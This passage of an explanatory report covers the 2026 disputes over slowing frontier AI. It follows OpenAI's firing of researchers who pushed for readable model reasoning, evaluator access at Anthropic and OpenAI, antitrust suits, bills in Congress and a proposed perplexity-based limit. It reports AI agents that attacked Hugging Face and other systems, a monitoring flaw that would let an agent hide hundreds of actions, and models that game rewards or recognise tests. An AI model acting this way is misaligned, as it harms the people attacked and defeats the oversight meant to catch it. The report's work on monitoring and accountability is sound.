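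The two sides largely agreed on the goal. Korbak and Balesni, two of the researchers OpenAI later fired, had led *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which described readable reasoning as a valuable but imperfect safety tool. Pachocki and researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper recommended that developers measure and report monitorability, and a European Union code of practice now calls for such a report to the EU's AI Office.

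The industry lacked a rule that companies could check one another's compliance with. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, urged Pachocki to lead work on a shared standard with precise technical specifications. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, complained, fairly, that people were arguing about complicated designs on social media with almost no facts, though OpenAI was the company withholding them. He wanted the law to provide for independent audits.

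### From a proposal to a leak investigation

The argument inside OpenAI had begun before the story. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives the fullest account. Over the summer, Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that let models reason for longer without writing. Mikita Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, and Balesni had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He said he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.

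At the same time, OpenAI was deciding how much to show METR, the non-profit evaluator it had asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak feared that METR would not see enough. OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact.

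METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help. He and two METR employees spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

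So the same few people were campaigning for readable reasoning, talking to outside researchers as part of their jobs, and working near one of OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets. Within weeks of The Information's story, OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and others, and asked the first three to unlock their personal phones. Investigators found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the firings on 1 October.

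### Two accounts of the dismissals

The table combines the researchers' public statements with what OpenAI told reporters.

| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which was his job | Did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face inquiry |
| Balesni | OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He says he never shared company secrets | Had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings |
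| Wang, a programme manager on the safety team | OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She says she still had access from recruiting work, had asked to lose it, and reported opening one sensitive email by mistake | Had no problem with the access itself |
| Underlying reason | They had pressed for readable reasoning and worked with outsiders | They had broken clear policies on sensitive information |
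| Form of the explanation | Nothing in writing about what they had mishandled | Keeps employment matters private |

OpenAI also claimed to have found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three published (statement reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It did not describe the breach. It told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

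Nobody outside the investigation knows what information the three supposedly mishandled, who received it, or whether OpenAI told them about the further breach. The source of the leak is also unknown. Balesni said investigators had named Greenblatt as the suspect. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny being the source.

The researchers' suspicion is reasonable. OpenAI fired three prominent advocates of the same cause at once, and the reasons they say they were given differ from one another and from the company's public statements. The firings also reminded some outsiders of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board.

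But OpenAI had tolerated much open criticism from these people. Korbak had written shortly before that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. He had also defended the company in September by explaining that Astra was not the unmonitorable model some people feared. Firing him was a poor way to reduce attention on monitorability, if that was OpenAI's main aim.

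A third possibility is that the leak investigation led to the people with the most outside contacts, who had those contacts because they worked on safety. In that case OpenAI could honestly deny punishing them for their opinions, yet they would have lost their jobs for something closely connected with their safety work. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, goes further and says the accusations "now seem to be false". He thinks OpenAI was angry about the leak and fired people who were close to it. He gives no evidence for this, and the public record doesn't show whether he is right.

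### The letter and the fear among staff

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. OpenAI had dropped its standard ban on criticism by former employees in 2024, after a scandal over its exit agreements. The letter mainly asked OpenAI to honor its promise to bring outside auditors into the company, keep its models monitorable, and let safety researchers talk openly with their counterparts elsewhere. It also asked for clear rules on working with outside groups, so that staff would not have to guess what could get them fired.

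OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the recommendations. thezvi points out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it, and that it could reassure staff only by doing something that would hurt the company if it were insincere. Publishing the rules the three had asked for would be a fairly easy start.

Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he is in a dispute with the company. But the fear would be rational even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, because OpenAI gave no details and an employee who talks to METR cannot tell how to avoid the same mistake.

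The law only partly protects such an employee, because the protections in California's SB 53 do not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams.

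CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval. METR, at the third level, can also publish without approval and has employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

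The terms came from hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

The agreement gives METR no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. People had been arguing about architecture since The Information's story, and if Anthropic adopted recurrent depth, its evaluators might have no right to know. They could still measure the effects, as the UK institute did when it made Astra solve problems without writing. Those measurements might show that a model had become harder to monitor, but not why, or how easily the company could make it even harder to monitor.

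Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and answer to the state, while Anthropic chose METR and negotiated its terms. The work did lead to public reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, which METR published on 20 October and 5 November.

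OpenAI's arrangement was narrower. From 21 July to 11 August, before either chief executive made his promise, it had let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research test the system that monitors its internal agents. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the OpenAI computers they used stayed in the building. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions.

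The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

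The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a company has missed, even in three weeks. It did less to build trust between rivals, because Anthropic could not tell from a redacted summary how safe OpenAI's system was. METR and Redwood expected more openness in future evaluations.

### The case for a union

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, so evaluation works less well when staff are afraid to talk. Alexander thinks employees should protect themselves by organising. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin had announced in September, was already helping interested workers and looking into ways to do more.

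He does not think they need a formally recognised union. Two or more employees acting together over their working conditions already have some legal protection, and a company would find it hard to replace a dozen leading researchers. He suggests that staff could demand fair disciplinary procedures, enough people on safety teams, or a deadline for giving outside evaluators access. A staff organisation could also make a company's promises more believable, because someone inside would object if executives broke them.

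His most ambitious idea concerns looped models. If OpenAI's executives said they must build one because Anthropic would otherwise do it first, organised staff at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to strike if Anthropic built one. If both groups agreed to strike, each company could be confident that its rival would also go slow, as the earlier payoff example required.

US law supports part of this plan. The National Labor Relations Act protects workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union machinists who were fired for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. AI staff who jointly demanded clear rules on talking to auditors would have a good claim to this protection, since those rules determine who gets fired.

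The Act does not cover supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees, among other powers. The courts also exclude managers who shape company policy. Both exclusions depend on a person's actual authority, so calling everyone a "member of technical staff" does not affect who is covered. An ordinary researcher would probably be protected, but the head of a pretraining team probably would not. The people best placed to stop a training run could therefore have the least legal protection if they were fired for trying.

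Strikes over public safety have weaker legal protection. The Supreme Court ruled in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that workers may campaign on issues beyond their own workplace, but said the link to their interests as employees can become too weak for the law to protect them. Alexander concedes that the danger of AI destroying the world would probably not count as a workplace issue. He suggests starting with recursive self-improvement, because it would automate researchers' own jobs. This is a better legal argument, although a company could reply that the strikers' real aim was to control its products.

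Legal protection also depends on the form of protest. Staff who stayed at work but refused to build a looped model would generally lose protection, because the law does not usually let employees choose their tasks while still drawing their pay. Employees who criticise their employer in public can also lose protection. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television station technicians who, during a dispute with their employer, handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning the dispute. A leaflet calling a model unsafe would be better protected if it also made a demand about working conditions.

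Even when a strike over working conditions is lawful, an employer may hire permanent replacements for the strikers. Replaced strikers keep a right to return when suitable jobs open up, although Alexander describes replacement as a way to fire them afterwards.

The agreement between two companies' staffs is the riskiest part of the plan. Antitrust law lets unions pursue their members' interests, but the exemption does not cover helping employers restrict competition among themselves. If Altman and Amodei quietly encouraged the deal, it could look like an agreement between the companies. Alexander admits the deal might be on the border of legality, and thinks the publicity would make up for weak penalties.

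He may also be right that scarcity protects researchers better than the law does, but the evidence from earlier disputes is mixed. OpenAI's staff got Altman back in 2023, while Google's staff could not get Timnit Gebru reinstated. Few of OpenAI's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, so a strike over monitorability would probably start with much less support than the campaign for Altman. The strikers' demands could also reduce the value of their own shares.

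### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September with a public warning, got more attention in a few days than most internal campaigns get in months, but he could no longer see what Anthropic was building. The three OpenAI researchers stayed at their company, and their proposals reached the chief scientist and a board member. They helped outsiders investigate a serious accident, and Korbak was trying to find out why Astra could control its written reasoning so well. OpenAI fired them before they had obtained a binding commitment, and lost three people who knew the problem well.

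Whether it is better to stay or leave depends partly on the job. If a pretraining researcher leaves the industry, the company loses some of its ability to build the next model, though it may soon hire a replacement. If someone who checks models leaves, the company may build the same model with less scrutiny. Safety staff therefore have a stronger reason to stay, as long as they can still report what they find and someone acts on it. But anyone can go on believing that things would be worse without them, as Hirschman warned about officials during the Vietnam War.

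Alexander also recommends that people consider threatening to resign unless the company agrees to a specific demand before they actually quit. He refers potential whistleblowers to Psst, a non-profit that gives technology workers legal advice, and warns them against complaining internally and then leaking the same complaint, because the company will easily guess who did it. If OpenAI's investigators reasoned that way in September, the three were natural suspects because they were known for raising an issue, whether or not they had leaked anything.

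Alexander also urges staff to act soon, because he thinks recursive self-improvement could start to make researchers replaceable as early as 2027.

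## September to December 2026: courts, legislators, protesters and rivals contest the pace

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down together. Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to do this six days earlier. Eight weeks after that lawsuit, four advocacy groups sued the same companies and Meta for not stopping. By early December, members of Congress had drafted several bills that would let the government decide whether companies should slow down or stop, and OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about how to measure a limit.

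### Sued for slowing down together

The subscribers filed their case in a federal court in northern California and hope to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. They say the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers date the alleged agreement mainly to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it.

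The subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They argue that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private deals between companies controlled its safety.

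A 1978 Supreme Court ruling, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, supports them on this point. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. AI companies that agreed to cap their models would therefore have trouble defending the cap by saying that racing was dangerous.

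But the subscribers first have to prove that an agreement exists. Three executives agreed with a rival's essay, which is weak evidence of one because they set no common limit or penalty for exceeding it. The subscribers also cite "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter in which AI company employees asked the US government for help, but courts generally protect competitors who lobby together for a law. Harm may also be difficult to show, because Anthropic kept releasing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and Fable 5.2 in November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches' commentary on the company's stock-market listing.

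If the subscribers won, federal law would entitle them to three times their losses, and they could ask for an order ending the agreement. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December.

### The waiver Amodei wanted

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and, in his essay, asked the US government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" them to talk by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work.

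Altman and Amodei could both be right, because they seem to have had different activities in mind. Altman was talking about giving people confidence in OpenAI's safety. OpenAI can do much of that alone by letting in outside evaluators and publishing their findings, and comparing test methods with a rival doesn't restrict what either company sells. An agreement to keep training runs below a shared limit would directly restrict what they sell, so the companies need Amodei's waiver more as they get closer to slowing down together.

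The government would also have to choose the right kind of antitrust protection. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs like the four subscribers could still sue. Only a statute can protect companies from those suits. The Defense Production Act already does this for some purposes, by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervised.

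### Sued for not stopping

Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund filed their suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November. They want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or releasing new models. People could keep using the existing chatbots, as Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* points out.

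The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They say the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning interference with public health or with people's use of their property, including computer systems. They cite agents that hacked private companies, got into government databases and submitted a false police report. They also quote the companies' executives and claim that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems" (CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*).

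To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may well meet this requirement.

The order they want will be harder to get. In a typical nuisance case, a judge stops a particular activity, such as a factory's pollution of a river. Here the judge would have to define what counts as a new model, decide which safeguards were good enough and supervise five companies, perhaps for years. Many judges would consider that a job for legislators. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the groups' complaint, told Common Dreams that the companies "must match their rhetoric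 with action".

That rhetoric is a large part of the groups' case. Executives who never mention catastrophe give plaintiffs less to quote, so the suit could discourage the people who know most about the risks from discussing them.

Under California's rules, a defendant has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the companies' first formal answers were not due before mid-December.

Several states have asked for narrower orders. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and preferred industry-wide rules. In November, Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that Florida's request was still pending.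 Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

A company named in both the September and November suits could satisfy both sets of plaintiffs only by slowing down alone, which is the worst outcome for a company in the earlier payoff example.

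### Who could block a model

The bills in Congress differ mainly in who could stop a company and how early.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | When | Stage by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban | Congress itself, by banning superintelligence permanently | Before anyone develops it | Plans announced on 3 September |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | When a company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", even during development (July version) | Revised by its Democratic sponsor |
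| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release, since every advanced model would need approval | Introduced by a Democratic senator |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary, advised by government evaluators inside the companies | Before internal use or public release, with emergency powers to halt work | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", or that could dominate people, for example by overthrowing the US government (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). Models already outperform people at many intellectual tasks, so a court would have to decide how many tasks a system must match people at before the ban applies. The other three proposals avoid this problem by leaving the decision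 to officials who can examine a particular model.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is the only one of the three newer bills to deal directly with scaling. The Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or limit the computing power and other inputs that go into its models. The Center could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval to release a model but might still be able to use an unapproved one to build the next.

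On 30 November, Amodei made a related proposal, asking Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days itself, with an exemption for safety and security research. The company itself decides what counts as safety research, and some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, could be described as either safety or capabilities research.

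The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, whereas Anthropic took five months to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. The commerce secretary would get the emergency powers almost at once, but they are meant for a crisis and would not set the ordinary pace of development.

By the autumn, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted the FRONTIER Act as part of a package that would override state laws on how companies develop models, for three years unless Congress renewed the measure. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law. In a September letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), more than fifteen organisations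 objected to trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones, and asked for the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. Amodei also opposes a broad override of state laws, according to thezvi.

None of the three newer bills would override stronger state laws, so the groups have won that argument for now. But Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. All the bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats won control in the November midterms and can reintroduce them, but enacting them would still require the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

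### The White House moves, but not to a law

President Trump first responded to Amodei and the other executives on 14 September, when he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, which means that nobody can enforce it in court. By early December the White House's SI Force, a task force on superintelligence, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

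The administration had gone from ridicule to a deadline in under three months, while still opposing large-scale regulation. It already had considerable power over releases in practice, as its treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that summer showed. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect turn that practice into law, so companies would at least know the rules beforehand.

Trump's main reason for resisting regulation was competition with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the assumption that a slowdown would give up the American lead. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not train on American models' outputs, copy methods that others have already tested and learn from leaked ideas. If American companies held back each release for six months,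 Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

These estimates depend on how much Chinese companies gain by following, which is hard to measure, and those companies might do more original research if they had less to copy. Still, the estimates weaken Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the United States cannot slow down unless China does. *China Daily* objected to Amodei's plan, saying that a global safety framework without China was "not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

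### Protesters and polls

On 9 November protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices in Manhattan to oppose its planned share sale. Police arrested five of them for blocking an employee entrance. Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit organised the protest, mainly over financial concerns. One activist, Jonathan Westin, feared that Anthropic and the rest of the industry could crash the global economy. Much of this argument would apply to any financial bubble, whereas the hunger strikers of 2025 had wanted companies to leave the AI race because of what they were building. Both groups might still support the same policy, since less investment would probably slow scaling.

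Opinion polls suggest that a much larger public wants more regulation. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). But people who want stricter rules on fraud or children's chatbots may still look forward to better models.

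Voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown, according to a poll published in early December for the newsletter Transformer. Support for a general idea often falls when pollsters mention a drawback, such as losing ground to China, so the result is weak evidence of which of the bills voters would accept.

### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they wanted to control the pace of frontier AI development, but a shared limit needs a number that both can measure. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Because perplexity comes from pretraining, a company could check it before spending months on later training.

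To measure perplexity, researchers give a model text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse its sign, average the results and then undo the logarithm with the exponential function:

Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are about 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, and exp(1.386) is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect prediction would give 1.

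The average before the last step of the perplexity calculation is the log-perplexity, or the loss in the 2020 scaling laws. OpenAI published log-perplexity values for several generations of models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Major abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8, and after OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

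He proposed that developers agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone would be a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring. The proposal might also help OpenAI respond to criticism of Astra by making further progress depend on solving the problem Astra had made worse.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI could become, because even a perfectly aligned system might end up beyond human control. Developers could raise the limits as safeguards improved. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*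 (2026). Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Perplexity also can't be used to compare a model with a person, because even fairly old models predict text better than people do. The companies would have to find another way to learn which abilities correspond to which score.

### Kaplan's objections

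Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. As lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, he had done as much as anyone to establish loss as a measure of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve and praised loss as a research tool, but thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit.

His main objection was that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models:

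| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example in which a company trains an excellent model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

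Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score. This may have happened with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's larger models showed less misaligned behaviour in its automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so a limit on pretraining might block a relatively safe way to improve models. Kaplan cautioned that models have also become better at recognising tests, which makes such scores harder to trust.

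According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting store of unused progress an overhang. A company that later broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could quickly make up much of the lost ground. Larsen and colleagues still thought the limit worthwhile, because even a temporary delay gives time for safety work, and companies could amend the standard as they found its flaws. But they wanted a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki had not proposed.

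Pachocki had already acknowledged four weaknesses of perplexity, summarised in Mint's *Explained*, including that it misses advances outside pretraining. He wanted other measurements alongside it. Kaplan also wanted a combination of measures, including capability tests after all training is finished, tests of whether models can evade monitors, external auditors inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. The two disagreed about how much to rely on perplexity.

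Perplexity has one clear advantage over the older idea of limiting computing power, because companies keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee making this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Kaplan revealed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Legislators wrote that law in 2025 for the largest models, so it may miss many of the best models of 2026.

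A common limit would also bring back the antitrust problem. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that laboratories could adopt individually, which would be safer in court than signing an agreement. But if each company promised to stop at the same limit because the others had, the subscribers' lawyers would have much better evidence than they had in September.

### Slowing down as a listed company

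Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. In its prospectus, the company had warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. It also disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. By the time Amodei announced the delay publicly on 30 November, it was set to last at least six weeks, from November to January.

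Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins. That is fair, but the listing made Anthropic's promise easier to believe, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to expensive lawsuits. The delay was therefore probably real, as the commentary accepts.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. That is weak evidence that investors approved of the delay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day and funds that track them had to buy it. Ordinary shareholders could not have blocked the delay, since the founders control a small majority of the general votes. They can still put pressure on the company by selling, because a lasting fall in the share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to pay researchers in shares.

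Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity, roughly $800 billion, constrain it more, because it owes the money whether or not it trains anything. If the payments fell evenly over ten years, they would come to $80 billion a year, or about $9 billion during a six-week delay. Anthropic could use the same chips to serve customers or study safety, so it can postpone a training run fairly cheaply while its existing models sell well. Holding back a finished model costs more, because customers would have paid for it and a rival may release something similar. Amodei said that by keeping Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

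OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September to improve safety and security, and said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost". A delay that applied to every American developer would cost each of them less than pausing alone, because customers could not switch to a newer American model. ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese companies. Investors in a company with large fixed payments may therefore have more reason to accept a legal limit than a voluntary one.

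## What research on AI workers and companies shows about these conflicts

Most of what outsiders know about these disputes comes from journalists, courts and the people involved. Researchers have rarely studied frontier AI companies from the inside. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of how companies try to build AI responsibly. Most of those studies covered older kinds of machine learning rather than systems like ChatGPT, and the review recommends studying OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind directly. For now, the best evidence comes from a few small interview studies, collections of past protest cases, and comparisons of companies' published policies.

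### Models that companies keep for themselves

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The others came from non-profits and other companies.

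Twenty of the 25 interviewees ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers also asked whether companies would release models that could do such research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep those models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it was more complicated. The ten-of-20 figure is safer to rely on than the 17 of 25 in the paper's abstract, which is for a looser expectation that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such systems for themselves.

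People who expected secrecy mostly thought companies would want to stay ahead of rivals, or that computing power was too scarce to use for customers. One former frontier researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A start-up founder disagreed, arguing that the companies had to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors wanted to see revenue.

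Both sides were partly right about 2026. Anthropic kept Mythos back for months, then sold a public version of a newer model in the same class. Its internal use of AI grew enormously. Pistillo and colleagues report that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Seven interviewees had said governments might stop companies from keeping their best models to themselves. In June 2026 the US government did nearly the opposite and made Anthropic withdraw two models from the public.

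Ten participants came through the interviewers' own contacts and referrals, so the sample was not random. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted the answers into categories. The study is therefore better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view.

### Doubt among the people closest to a model

MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts that the people who produce test results will trust them less than managers do, and that outsiders will also have large doubts. The interviews fit the prediction about outsiders, since researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. But everyone interviewed from a frontier company was a research scientist, so the interviews cannot show whether managers were more confident than their staff. The questions were also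 about the future of AI rather than how much people trust a particular safety test.

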